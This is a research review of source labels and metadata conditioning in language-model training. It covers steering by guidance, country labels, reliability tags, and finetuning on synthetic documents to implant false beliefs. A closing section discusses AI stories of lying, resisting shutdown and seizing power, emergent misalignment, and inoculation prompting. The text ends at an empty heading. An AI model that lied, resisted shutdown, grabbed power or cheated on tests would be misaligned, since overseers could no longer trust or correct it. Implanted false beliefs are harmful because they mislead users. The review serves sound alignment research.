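Guidance distorts the models' probabilities, so Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi could not use ordinary multiple-choice scoring. They had the models continue 50 unfinished sentences about health and 50 about history for 64 tokens each, and had GPT-4o rate the results from 1 to 10 in three separate runs. The guided text used $g = 1.5$, which they had picked by comparing judge scores at several values. If they used the same prompts to pick $g$ and to run the test, the results somewhat favor guidance.

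| Subject | Label | Trained with labels: no label | Guided | Standard model: no label | Guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | medicalxpress.com | 8.19 | 8.70 | 7.98 | 8.12 |
| Health | Topic and format | 8.01 | 9.07 | 7.75 | 7.66 |
| Health | Quality score of 5 | 8.20 | 8.69 | 8.37 | 8.09 |
| History | britannica.com | 5.70 | 6.73 | 4.88 | 6.45 |
| History | Topic and format | 5.35 | 7.15 | 5.19 | 6.04 |
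| History | Quality score of 5 | 5.36 | 6.45 | 5.52 | 7.04 |

Putting the label in front without amplifying it raised the labelled models' scores by an average of less than 0.1. With guidance, their scores rose by 0.7 on health and 1.3 on history.

Topic labels brought the largest gains in these models, 1.1 points on health and 1.8 on history, compared with 0.5 and 1.0 for web addresses. Only addresses had made training faster in these experiments, so the best label for steering is not necessarily the best for training. A topic label states the subject and format directly, while a model must learn during training what medicalxpress.com publishes.

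The standard model's three unlabelled scores for each subject give a rough idea of the noise. They should be repeats of the same measurement, since no label is involved, but they range from 7.75 to 8.37 on health and from 4.88 to 5.52 on history. Gains of half a point are therefore weak evidence, but the gains from topic labels are clearly larger than the noise.

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi conclude that models trained with labels are easier to steer. Their health results support this, because guidance had no effect on the standard model's health scores. On history, guidance raised the scores of the standard and labelled models equally, by 1.3 points on average. With the quality label, the standard model scored higher on history than the labelled model, at 7.04 against 6.45. The topic label was the only one that gave the labelled model a clearly larger gain than the standard model on both subjects.

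### Subject, style and truth

The judge gave one score for coherence, correctness, reasonableness and relevance, so a higher score does not necessarily mean fewer errors. For example, one health prompt asked for common causes of balance problems in older people. The unlabelled text scored 5.5, and the judge called it clear but general and a little repetitive. The guided text listed changes in the inner ear, Parkinson's disease, stroke and vitamin B12 deficiency, and scored 9.0 for being comprehensive and informative. It contains more correct information and also reads more like a medical article, and the score does not show how much each difference contributed.

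The completions of "Paris is known for" changed in style with the source label but did not become more accurate. With reddit.com, the model wrote casually about food and nightlife. With nytimes.com, it produced a tidy list of claims, including the false one that Paris is the largest city in Europe. With medicalxpress.com, it shifted to medicine and credited Paris with discovering insulin and the X-ray, which were actually discovered in Toronto and Würzburg.

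Labels like these reflect several properties of a source. Probes by Fan and colleagues suggested that models learn about both writing style and quality from addresses, so choosing an address will probably shift both. To isolate accuracy, a test needs labels that differ in reliability but not in style. Experiments can do this by marking some of the training text as false, or by using questions whose correct answer depends on the label while the style stays fixed.

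### News from many countries

*MAPLE* uses the fixed-style approach. A model that answers "September" when asked when the school year starts is right about the United States and wrong about Australia. It may well be able to give both answers but default to the more common one. Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos built LocalNewsQA, a benchmark of 18,700 multiple-choice questions, to test whether a label makes the model switch to the other answer. Of these questions, 17,000 name the country. The other 1,700 leave it out, and each comes with a second country for which a different option is correct.

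A language model wrote the candidate questions, and an automatic check against web sources removed more than half. Three people then reviewed 100 of the final questions and accepted 96. They rejected the other four, all from the 50 questions that didn't name the country, mostly because the answer hardly differed between the two places.

The models trained on English-language news, with no cooldown. Some saw each article's web address, country and continent before its text, and each of these has a counterpart trained on the same articles without the labels. Of the 33 main models, ten have 500 million parameters and 23 have 1 billion. Two additional models have 3 billion.

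The main measure is the switch rate, shown in the table. It is the percentage of the 1,700 country pairs for which the model prefers each country's answer to the other's when the label names that country.

| Parameters | No labels at all | Labels in training only | Labels in use only | Labels in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 7.8 |
| 3 billion | 0 | 0 | 21.4 | 24.1 |

The zeros follow from the design, because without a label the two prompts in a pair are identical. The last two columns show the effect of training with labels, which added 1.7 points at 1 billion parameters and 2.8 at 3 billion, or about 30 and 47 pairs. Mukherjee and colleagues describe this as a benefit that grows with model size. It does grow in points, but it fell from 22% to 11% as a share of all switches, because the larger model is much better at using a label it has never trained on. Each size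 also had only one training run of each kind, and the prompts for the two sizes differed in wording and layout.

Below the label, which gave the address and country, the prompt for the 1-billion-parameter models had a plain sentence stating which country the question was about. The prompt for the 3-billion-parameter models had an instruction to answer for that country and not a different one. A model trained without labels could also use this text, so labelled training might make more difference if the prompt contained only the label.

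Mukherjee and colleagues compared the accuracy of models that had labels in both training and use with that of models that had labels in neither. When questions left out the country, the labels raised accuracy by 6.7 points at 1 billion parameters and 9.2 at 3 billion. When questions already named the country, the gains were only 0.9 and 2.1 points. The averaging formula predicts this pattern. These gains again combine the effects of training and the prompt.

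Wrong labels lowered accuracy, and it fell further as the researchers corrupted a larger share of them, so the model evidently relies on the labels. But labels could not make up for missing articles, because a label only selects among things the model has already learned. When the training text left out a whole continent, the model predicted that continent's news less well, with or without labels.

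Models from other developers serve as a comparison because none of them had trained on these labels. With the label only in the prompt, Qwen2.5-3B switched on 25.3% of the pairs, about the same as the 3-billion-parameter *MAPLE* model. Qwen had trained on far more text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of labels, but ordinary training at scale can evidently produce as much switching. The labels also lowered Qwen's accuracy by 3.7 points on questions that already named the country, perhaps because the unfamiliar lines at the top were a distraction.

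### Naming the source in plain words

If ordinary models respond to labels they have never trained on, a user might get the same effect by asking. Weller, Marone and colleagues (2023), in *According to*, added instructions such as "Answer according to Wikipedia" to questions and measured how much of each response came word for word from Wikipedia. For a response $Y$, their measure is

$$\text{QUIP}(Y) = \frac{\text{number of 25-character sequences in } Y \text{ that occur in Wikipedia}}{\text{number of 25-character sequences in } Y}$$

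Wikipedia's own articles score 99.9%, and documents from a broad collection of training text score about 17%. The score measures wording rather than truth, though the two are related. Weller and colleagues checked responses by hand and found false claims in 20% of those scoring below 0.25 and in 6% of those scoring above 0.75.

The table shows three of the many phrasings tested on ChatGPT. For each of two question sets, Natural Questions and HotpotQA, it gives the quoting measure as a percentage next to the score for correct answers.

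| Added instruction | Natural Questions: quoting | Correct | HotpotQA: quoting | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.8 | 32.9 | 28.3 | 35.7 |
| Answer according to Wikipedia | 34.3 | 34.8 | 29.2 | 36.6 |
| A claim to have found a direct quote there | 33.8 | 27.6 | 28.1 | 33.1 |

The simple instruction raised both measures by one or two points. The phrasing about a direct quote raised quoting on Natural Questions by one point but lowered accuracy by more than five. This is good evidence that an instruction can make responses sound more like Wikipedia while making them less accurate.

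On a third set, ELI5, the prompt "Answer according to Wikipedia" raised quoting from 24.1 to 26.5 and lowered the score from 22.7 to 21.7. The answers had not necessarily become worse, because the score depends on how closely their wording matches answers written on Reddit, and the prompt had moved them toward Wikipedia's style.

Instructions to use a different source, or to avoid Wikipedia, left quoting unchanged or reduced it, so longer prompts alone do not explain the increase. When one of the best-performing instructions was tested on other models, quoting and task scores rose by 5% to 105% of their original values, and larger models generally responded more strongly.

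The gains in accuracy are of the same order as the half point from MeCo's invented addresses, and they require no change to pretraining. The comparison is loose because Weller and colleagues mostly used models trained to follow instructions, while Gao and colleagues used models that had only been pretrained. A direct test would give a MeCo model and a standard model the same questions with a label, with a sentence naming the source, and with both.

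### After instruction tuning

Tuning a model on unlabelled instructions and conversations is like a further cooldown, and it may or may not weaken the model's response to labels.

*MAPLE* contains the nearest test with source labels. Mukherjee and colleagues tuned their models on Alpaca, a set of instructions with responses, using LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. The table compares results before and after tuning for the models that had labels in both training and use. The accuracy gain is measured against models with no labels at all, on the questions that didn't mention the country.

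| Parameters | Stage | Pairs switched | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | Pretrained | 8.2% | 6.7 |
| 1 billion | Tuned | 6.5% | 4.4 |
| 3 billion | Pretrained | 25.1% | 9.2 |
| 3 billion | Tuned | 13.6% | 10.1 |

Steering still worked after tuning, but the larger model switched its answer only about half as often as before. The tuning examples may be partly responsible. They kept the label format but attached invented addresses and a country to instructions unrelated to that country, so a model could learn that the label is irrelevant. Tuning without labels might have better preserved their meaning, or it might have further weakened the model's habit of using them. The results don't include a tuned model that saw labels only at inference, so they don't show how much of the remaining response came from pretraining.

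*Steerable by Design* tested steering on a 3-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on about 540 million tokens, mostly conversations. Castillo, Liu and colleagues steered the model toward each of 100 concepts while it answered ten instructions, then had a language model judge whether the concept appeared and the response was fluent and followed the instruction. The model's labels are learned features in a separate channel, so the results may not carry over to web addresses.

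The model still responded strongly to its labels. It expressed the concepts about as well as two more capable models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and SmolLM3-3B, did when the prompt asked for them, though its responses were of lower quality overall. It was also more robust to adversarial text in the prompt that worked against the steering. In a comparison at 400 million parameters, with the same data and training recipe, the model with the separate channel steered more strongly or more fluently than the conventional one. These tests don't measure accuracy, since a response can express a concept perfectly and be false.

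The fine-tuning included 140 million tokens of steered conversations, which gave the model further practice with its labels. To check how much such practice could achieve without labelled pretraining, Castillo and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, an ordinary pretrained model of similar size, on the same conversations with the concept written in the prompt. When there was no adversarial text, Pythia-2.8B steered more strongly than the model that had trained with labels from the start.

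## Experiments on labelling text as reliable, false or fictional

A label might be useful even if users never put it in a prompt. If rumors, satire and novels were labelled during training, the model could learn how people write such texts and what happens in them, yet leave their claims out of its answers by default. In the averaging formula, the false claims would belong to $p(y \mid x, c)$ for the fiction and rumor sources, and an ordinary question would give those sources little weight.

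The alternative is to remove such text, but that has a drawback. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) compares two versions of BERT, an early Google language model, each trained on 2 billion words. Training on fiction made the model better at keeping track of people throughout a text.

Researchers say that a model "believes" a claim if it answers and acts as though the claim were true. Nearly all the experiments on labels and belief finetune an already trained model on a small set of claims, and none includes a cooldown like MeCo's.

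### Tags that earn a reputation

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model can learn which of two sources to rely on. They finetuned Pythia-2.8B on facts about 4,000 famous people and replaced most of the names with random aliases. A "definition" gives a tag, an alias and a name, such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". The tag is also a random string, so the model can learn its meaning only from the finetuning data.

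In the first stage, the model trained on definitions of the aliases and, in separate documents, on questions and answers about them. Definitions with one tag always agreed with the answers, and definitions with the other tag never did. For example, if a definition with the first tag linked xyz to Cleopatra, the answer to "What did xyz do?" was "queen".

In the second stage, the model trained only on definitions of new aliases, each marked with one of the two tags. Krasheninnikov and colleagues then asked questions about these aliases, and this time the correct answers agreed with the definitions for both tags. The model still did better on aliases with the reliable tag. Nothing in the second stage rewarded this difference, since the training data contained no questions and the loss on the definitions was essentially the same for both tags. The first stage had changed how the model learned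 from later text, an effect they call implicit meta-learning.

They describe the differences as small but significant, based on 20 runs with fresh tags and aliases. The gap was wider when they asked the model directly for the name behind an alias. But on that question the model did best on definitions with a third tag that it had never seen, a result they cannot explain. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a model discounts a source with a bad record than that it gives extra credit to one with a good record.

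Further runs used less dependable tags. When a tag's definitions were right half the time, the model ignored the tag. As the tags became more informative, the difference between how much the model relied on the good source and on the bad source grew. When the tags were 95% reliable, the model relied more on the good source's few wrong definitions than on the bad source's few correct ones, even though it had also trained on answers that showed which definitions were correct.

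The effect first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters and grew with model size. A small transformer trained from scratch on a number puzzle also showed it, but weakly. Larger batches weakened the effect, which could matter for pretraining, where batches are large. But larger batches also lowered scores in general, so it is unclear why the effect weakened.

### Why a tag might change learning

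Krasheninnikov and colleagues discuss two mechanisms. The first is gradient alignment. A training step on a definition helps with a question about the same alias if both call for similar changes to the parameters. For $n$ definitions $d_i$, each with $k$ questions $q_{ij}$, they measured

$$\frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\cos\bigl(\nabla \mathcal{L}(d_i),\, \nabla \mathcal{L}(q_{ij})\bigr)$$

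where $\nabla \mathcal{L}$ is the gradient of the loss and the cosine is 1 for gradients that point the same way. After the first stage, the alignment was higher for new definitions with the reliable tag, although the model had not yet trained on any of them. This supports the mechanism but leaves open why training produces the alignment.

The second mechanism is selective retrieval, in which the model stores definitions from the two sources differently and learns to retrieve only the reliable ones. In the simplest version, the model would identify which tag had come with the alias when answering a question. Linear probes could not recover the tag from the model's activations in the standard setup, which counts against this version. The model could still be retrieving from only one of the places where it stores definitions, without representing which tag a definition had.

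The tags may also have come to mean something like "is" and "is not". Krasheninnikov and colleagues explored this by running the second stage alone with those words in place of the random tags. The model learned more from the "is" statements than from the "is not" statements when tested on the name behind an alias, but not when tested on attributes such as the person's country. Even an explicit negation next to the claim therefore had only a limited effect.

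In Allen-Zhu and Li's junk-text experiment, the tag marked text that recurred often, whereas here it marks text that agrees with other training data. Agreement is closer to truth than recurrence is, but Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings could also look consistent if enough of the training text repeats them.

### Documents with a warning at the top

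A more direct approach is to state in the document that it is false. Researchers have tested this with synthetic document finetuning, where another language model writes thousands of articles, forum posts and textbook passages that all treat one invented claim as true. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) finetuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 such documents for each claim, together with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The claims range from plausible (Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane) to absurd (gravity follows an inverse cube law).

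They then began every document with a warning that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version also identified the false parts. Both warnings weakened belief in the absurd claims but had little or no effect on belief in the more plausible ones. The model could understand the warning, since it easily recognized the documents as untrustworthy when asked, but training on them still instilled the claims.

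Penman (2026), in *Epistemic Goggles*, got a similar result with Qwen3-8B, using warnings at both ends of each document. Two of his tests used about 10,000 documents each. One set was about the false claim that the singer Ed Sheeran had won an Olympic 100-meter race, and the other was about an invented dentist. The other tests used short finetuning runs on invented novelists and on 50 other invented subjects. The table gives the percentage of answers that treated the claim as false. The last two rows show results for methods that use no warning in the documents.

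| Training | Sheeran | Dentist | Novelists | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 22 | 30 | 1 | 7 |
| Warnings at the start and end | 22 | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| Edited gradients | 94 | 76 | 89 | 94 |
| Imitating a model told that the claim is fictional | 95 | 100 | Not tested | Not tested |

The warnings made no clear difference. Results without a warning varied widely between runs, so the low figure for the dentist is weak evidence that the warnings did harm. According to Penman, Mayne and colleagues had already shown the same failure and named it negation neglect. They found that a model can in principle learn to keep the claim and the warning together, but that further finetuning eventually moves it away from this solution.

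One likely reason is that the training loss on documents with a warning does not penalize the model for also applying the claim elsewhere. For a document $x$ with a warning $m$, finetuning lowers $-\log p_\theta(x \mid m)$, and a model that applies the claim only after the warning can reach the same loss as one that applies it everywhere. Their losses could differ only on text without the warning, but the web pages mixed into these experiments would rarely have mentioned the invented claims. In the experiment with random tags, by contrast, the questions and answers repeatedly showed the model when a tagged claim was wrong.

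The last two rows of the table show that a model can learn a claim as fiction if training rewards it for doing so. In the fourth row, the model also trained to match the answers of a copy that had been told the content was fictional. This method requires new questions for every subject. Penman's method, in the third row, uses a small network that adjusts the gradient of each training step. He trained the network once, and it also worked on subjects outside its training data. But he tested it only by finetuning adapters on one 8-billion-parameter model.

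### An instruction to pretend

Slocum and colleagues found one kind of text that kept a false claim out of the model's default behavior. They replaced the documents with conversations, each starting with a system prompt that called the claim false and told the model to pretend it was true. When they removed this prompt for testing, the model no longer treated the claim as true. The same instruction at the top of ordinary documents reduced the model's tendency to treat the claim as true but did not eliminate it.

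They suggest that the training changed the part of the model that handles role-play rather than the part that states facts. Another possible explanation is that the prompt contained a full account of the false claim, so the model could produce the responses without storing much. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the longer warning also summarized the claim and had little effect.

The result suggests that a label's effect in pretraining depends on the role it gives to the text that follows. A novel's label could work like an instruction to tell a story, whereas a false news report with a warning still looks like any other news report. But the success in conversations may depend on using a model already trained to follow instructions, and a model early in pretraining cannot follow them.

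### Masked tags and unmarked prompts

In their main experiments, Slocum and colleagues also used a method very close to metadata conditioning. They put the same short tag, "<DOCTAG>", in front of every synthetic document, masked it in the loss, and left it off the ordinary web pages. Half of the documents therefore had the tag, and the two kinds were mixed throughout. The test prompts had no tag.

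The tag made the model less likely to bring up the claim in conversations about other things, but it hardly reduced the model's belief in the claim when a question was directly about it. A label can thus limit when a model mentions a subject without limiting what it believes about that subject. However, the tag was neutral, and the model had no evidence that tagged documents were less reliable.

Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, found that finetuning on invented documents can also make a model worse at telling fact from fiction on unrelated subjects. After finetuning on documents about other subjects, Qwen3-14B gave the Tyrell Corporation, a company in the film *Blade Runner*, a 53% chance of being real, up from 3%. For Harry Potter, the figure rose from 1% to 55%. A masked tag lowered the average probability of being real that the model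 gave fictional entities from 51.7% to 25.7%, but it also weakened the behavior that the documents were meant to teach by 12.8 points on a 100-point scale.

The starting figures show that the model already treated Harry Potter as fictional before the finetuning, presumably because much of the web discusses him as a character in a book. A model can therefore learn from a famous novel in ordinary pretraining without mistaking it for a factual report. Labels would help more with obscure stories that nobody has reviewed and rumors that few other pages correct.

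Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, used a masked tag that stated the false fact, followed by a document that assumed it was true. They wanted one model that would believe whatever fact the tag contained, so they checked whether belief spread to prompts without the tag. At the lowest of three learning rates, $6 \times 10^{-5}$, training did not change belief without the tag. At two and four times that rate, the model came to believe the facts without the tag as well. With the tag, all three rates produced the same level of belief.

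This is the best evidence that a label can confine a claim, and it shows that the result depends on how strongly each document changes the model. However, unlike a domain name, the tag before each document contained the fact itself, so storing the fact helped the model less in predicting the text. Sutradhar and Roger also used only about 500 documents for each fact. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 and found that belief usually appears only after 2,000 to 10,000.

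### Marks at the start or beside each claim

The random tags that changed learning were next to the claim, in the same sentence, whereas the warnings that failed came at the ends of documents that were often hundreds of words long. Position might explain part of the difference in results, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to tell, including whether the model ever had evidence of the tag's reliability.

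Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, compared positions directly, but their purpose was to get a model to name the training document behind its answer. They further trained the 1.1-billion-parameter model TinyLlama on 100,000 documents made up of facts about invented people. Each document had its own identifier, placed at the start, at the end or after every sentence. They then trained the model to answer questions with an identifier, using half of the documents, and tested it on the other half.

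The model answered 88.8% of the questions correctly when the identifier followed every sentence, and its first choice of identifier was right for 47.3% of those correct answers. When the identifier appeared only at the start or only at the end, the model could hardly name sources for the documents in the test half. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that a single identifier becomes linked to the document as a whole rather than to the separate facts in it.

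The identifiers contained the first three letters of some surnames, which might have revealed the source. But the model still named the right source 39.8% of the time with random eight-digit identifiers, and its guesses were very different for questions about two people with the same surname, so the ability seems to be mostly real.

Putting the identifier at the start also made the answers themselves much worse than putting it elsewhere. Khalifa and colleagues think the model had learned to recall the facts after an identifier, which the questions did not include. This resembles the collapse of Gao and colleagues' model trained only on labelled text. A cooldown might have fixed the problem, but the experiment did not include one.

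Repeating the identifier increased the number of training tokens by about 80% and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Another version used fewer training tokens by putting the identifier at the end and training the model to recite the rest of the document before giving the identifier. This also worked on the test half, but it makes every answer longer.

A model could correctly attribute a claim to a satirical site and still assert the claim. Attribution would help if the model or its user then checked the source, and for that purpose a mark beside each claim looks more promising than MeCo's single label at the top.

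### Why a domain name is a poor sign of truth

The experiments with warnings use labels that are always accurate, but a domain name only identifies the publisher. A newspaper's domain can include news reports, opinion columns, horoscopes, a satirical column and a serialized novel. The full URL may distinguish them if its path includes a word such as "fiction", but many paths don't.

Reliable sites repeat false claims to discuss them. A fact-checking article may quote a rumor in its headline and refute it further down. An encyclopedia retells the plot of a novel in plain declarative sentences. If the model learned to trust every sentence labelled reliable, it would treat the rumor and the plot as fact. A model that ignored everything on a site known for hoaxes would lose a lot of correct information, because such a site still gets most names, dates and places right.

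The size of a site also matters. In an invented example, a hoax site publishes 100 claims, of which 40% are false, and a reliable site publishes 1,000, of which 2% are false. The hoax site then has 40 false claims and the reliable site has 20, so a third of all the false claims have the reliable label. The experiment with 95% dependable tags suggests that a model would be especially likely to accept these.

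Ratings of whole sites have the same limit. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, found that the credibility these models assign to news outlets correlates with Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings, but notes that those ratings are contested and centered on the English-speaking world. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) starts from the premise that a source's credibility depends on the claim. A medical journal's record on drug trials is weak evidence about the reliability of its editorials on tax policy.

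Tests that put the source in the prompt suggest that models may give too little weight to even an accurate label. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, found that 13 open-weight models preferred claims from governments and newspapers to claims from individuals and social media, but repeating the less credible claim reversed this preference. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), models had to summarize a subject from a reliable source while ignoring an unreliable one. When the reliable source was Reuters and the other was an unknown site, the unreliable text still influenced 43% of the summaries by Llama 3.3 70B and 24% of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) reports that Gemma and Qwen models moved toward a hinted answer even when the prompt described its source as 0% reliable.

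The sources named in the training text seem to have little influence on belief either. Slocum and colleagues rewrote their false documents to cite famous institutions, invented ones or none, and belief stayed about the same. But every document in each set supported the same claim, so the experiment didn't test the effect of source names when sources disagree.

### What a pretraining test would have to measure

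These results may not carry over to pretraining. In the finetuning experiments, the model is trained on many documents about a single claim after it has already learned about the world. In pretraining, false and true text about millions of subjects is mixed together, so the model has time to learn how reliable text with each label is. Timing alone can make a difference. Nutter and colleagues trained a pretrained checkpoint on their false documents, then added the resulting parameter changes to the finished model. The model believed the new claims about as strongly as after direct finetuning, but the damage to its ability to tell what was real was less than half as large on average.

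A pretraining test could add invented facts to a web corpus, some on sites that usually agree with the rest of the data and some on sites that often do not. The facts would need the same style and the same number of repetitions on both kinds of site, with a random choice of which facts go where. A second model would train on the same documents without labels. Let $B$ be the share of answers that follow the invented facts when the prompt has no label. The effect of the labels is then

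$$\Delta = \bigl(B^{\text{label}}_{\text{good}} - B^{\text{label}}_{\text{bad}}\bigr) - \bigl(B^{\text{plain}}_{\text{good}} - B^{\text{plain}}_{\text{bad}}\bigr)$$

where "good" and "bad" refer to the record of the site. If the labelled model accepts 80% of the facts from good sites and 30% from bad ones, and the unlabelled model accepts 80% and 65%, the labels account for 35 points. The second bracket is necessary because a model may learn to recognize an unreliable site from its other text without any label.

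The test should also put the bad site's label in the prompt. If the model can then recall the facts, it has learned them and leaves them out by default, as intended. Otherwise, the label has only kept the model from learning them, which filtering could have done with less effort. The results with random tags don't show which of these happened.

The cooldown text would matter too, because it shapes the model's default behavior. If this unlabelled text includes the invented facts, the model may state them as true by default. The experiment would therefore need at least two cooldowns, one with the ordinary mixture and one without text from the bad sites, with tests before and after each. The model trained without labels should go through the same two cooldowns for comparison.

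Direct questions would not be enough to test what a model believes. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on unmarked false documents. At a dose of 1,000, the models gave the false answer to a direct question at least 95.8% of the time, but in a game that depended on the same facts, false choices rose by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points compared with truthful training. Conversely, models trained on misleading posts about Australian bushfires sometimes dropped an inflated number of arrests but still asserted that people had been arrested for arson. Slocum and colleagues tested beliefs through practical tasks, rough estimates and debates as well as direct questions.

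Researchers would have to score short and long prompts separately, because *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* found that training with labels can make it harder for a model to infer the source from a short prompt. For example, a question about an invented event may contain no clue that the event comes from a novel. Researchers would also have to repeat the tests after instruction tuning, because a model that distinguishes fiction from fact after the cooldown could stop doing so when developers train it to answer every question as an assistant.

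## Evidence on uses for alignment

Alignment here means that a model acts as its developers and users intend. The web contains many novels, news reports and research papers in which AI systems lie, resist shutdown or seize power. A model trained on this text might learn to act the same way whenever a prompt describes it as an AI.

Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who writes as TurnTrout, described this worry and some possible remedies in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025). One remedy is to leave out stories and discussions of misbehaving AI. Another is conditional pretraining, the method that Korbak and colleagues used with their "good" and "bad" tags. Developers would label this text so that the model keeps the information but links the misbehaviour to the label. Following MeCo, they could then end training on unlabelled text chosen to give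 the model no such behaviour to imitate by default.

No published study appears to have tested this full method for alignment. The evidence comes from experiments on its parts.

It is also disputed whether self-fulfilling misalignment is a real concern. Turner told Transformer, in *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, that it is still "pretty hypothetical". In *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, AI Futures Project argues that adding one more story to the thousands that already exist makes almost no difference. If the effect does turn out to matter, they propose treating the training data, since nobody could stop the whole world from writing about AI.

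### Adding and removing text about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the first controlled test. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of DCLM and then on 50 billion tokens of mostly higher-quality text, a stage called midtraining. In some runs, about 1% of the text consisted of invented articles, papers and stories in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and acts well or badly. In another run, they used a blocklist to remove most text about AI. They did not label documents in any run.

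The test had 2,671 questions with two options each. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own goals. The table gives the percentage of bad choices before and after identical post-training on 2.15 million conversations and a set of ranked answers. Random guessing would give 50%.

| Invented documents added | Before post-training | After |
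|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7 | 34.9 |
| None, with AI text filtered out | 30.9 | 30.8 |
| AI behaving badly, throughout | 50.8 | 26.9 |
| AI behaving badly, midtraining only | 67.2 | 44.6 |
| AI behaving badly, in an extra 1 billion tokens at the end | 73.5 | 45.7 |
| AI behaving well, throughout | 9.2 | 13.2 |
| AI behaving well, midtraining only | 6.0 | 24.2 |
| AI behaving well, in an extra 1 billion tokens at the end | 0.9 | 15.2 |

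The documents about well-behaved AI had a large effect, including on 1,503 questions that had no matching documents. The evidence that the bad examples did harm is less clear. The rise from 44.7% to 50.8% takes the model from slightly better than chance to chance, and the score on the other 1,503 questions did not rise. Only the runs with bad examples introduced late went well past 50%.

The two runs with bad examples in midtraining used the same midtraining text, but one had also been trained on ten times as many bad examples earlier. Surprisingly, that run made fewer bad choices both before and after post-training, and after post-training it even did better than the model with no added documents. Tice and colleagues have no firm explanation, but suggest that early exposure may make the behavior easier for post-training to target. These are single runs, so I would not put much weight on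 the pattern, though the labelling proposal depends on bad examples doing little harm early and a lot of harm late, as they did here. A run with bad examples early and none late would test this more directly, but the experiments did not include one.

The late effect would probably be weaker in a MeCo cooldown. Tice and colleagues raised the learning rate back to three quarters of its original peak for both late stages, while MeCo's cooldown starts at about 12% of its peak. Half of Tice and colleagues' extra billion tokens were also invented documents about AI, a far larger share than in any ordinary web corpus.

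In one side experiment, a model trained on 28,872 stories about a virtuous being whose name was a special token. When the prompt identified the model as this being, it made fewer bad choices than the ordinary model. However, its other training text had gone through the AI filter, which by itself reduces bad choices. The stories were also much less effective than the documents about specific high-stakes choices.

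### What survives further training

*How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (OpenAI, March 2026) tested the same documents on a model about the size of OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini. One copy was trained on about 340 million tokens of good examples, a second on the same amount of bad examples, and a third on neither. All three then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning questions, without any safety training.

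On the questions from Tice and colleagues, the three models still ranked in the expected order, but their scores were closer together. On tests of chat behavior, the copy with good examples and the copy with bad examples mostly scored alike, and both did as well as the third copy or better. On tests where the model acts as an agent, such as coding tasks that it can pass only by cheating, the averages did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document may simply make alignment more salient to the model. These results are a reason not to expect much from a cooldown alone, at least with stories of this kind.

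Training on other kinds of documents may have more lasting effects. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models on texts that discuss the developer's specification of how the model should behave. Two models that later received the same finetuning could then adopt different values, depending on which specification their training texts discussed. The method also substantially reduced misbehavior in agent tests. Like OpenAI, they added documents without labeling any.

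### Inoculation prompting

The best evidence that a marker can keep a behavior out of a model's defaults comes from finetuning. In inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction that asks for an unwanted trait during finetuning, then leave it out when people use the model. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) finetuned GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers to math problems, written in capital letters. Without an added instruction, the model learned both habits. When each training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the finetuned model answered in English once the instruction was removed, but often still used capitals.

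A second experiment is closer to labelling part of a corpus. Half of the answers were in Spanish and half in French, and only the Spanish half had the instruction. The finetuned model reliably answered in French. When the instruction was left out of training entirely, the model used Spanish about 60% of the time.

The method also reduces emergent misalignment, in which finetuning on a narrow fault, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general. A prompt that called the model "a malicious, evil assistant" during finetuning removed most of the general misbehavior, though the model still learned to write insecure code.

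Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt makes the trait less surprising, which leaves less pressure to change the model as a whole. The size of the training signal shows why this is plausible. If the model gives the next token a probability $p$, and $z$ is that token's logit, then

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial z} = -(1 - p)$$

Suppose the first token of a harmful reply has a probability of 5% by default and 80% after the prompt. The prompt then reduces the push toward that token from 0.95 to 0.20. The remaining push may still change the default, since the formula does not show how much an update made with the prompt carries over to text without it.

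The explanation requires a prompt that already means something to the model. Neither an irrelevant string nor a prompt that mentioned coding but not the security flaws prevented emergent misalignment from insecure code. In a second paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Wichers and colleagues found that prompts that bring out the unwanted behavior more strongly before training also suppress it better afterwards. Developers can therefore compare prompts with little compute before finetuning.

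A pretraining label has no meaning to the model at first, so it would give little protection against the earliest labelled documents. But the model can learn the meaning through training. Tan and colleagues taught a model with 7 billion parameters to link invented personas with habits, such as "Alice" with capital letters. Prompts that relied on such a link worked as inoculation only after that training. Descriptive wording might also help, since the model would understand a label such as "story about an AI that deceives its users" sooner than a web address.

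### Why the cooldown text matters

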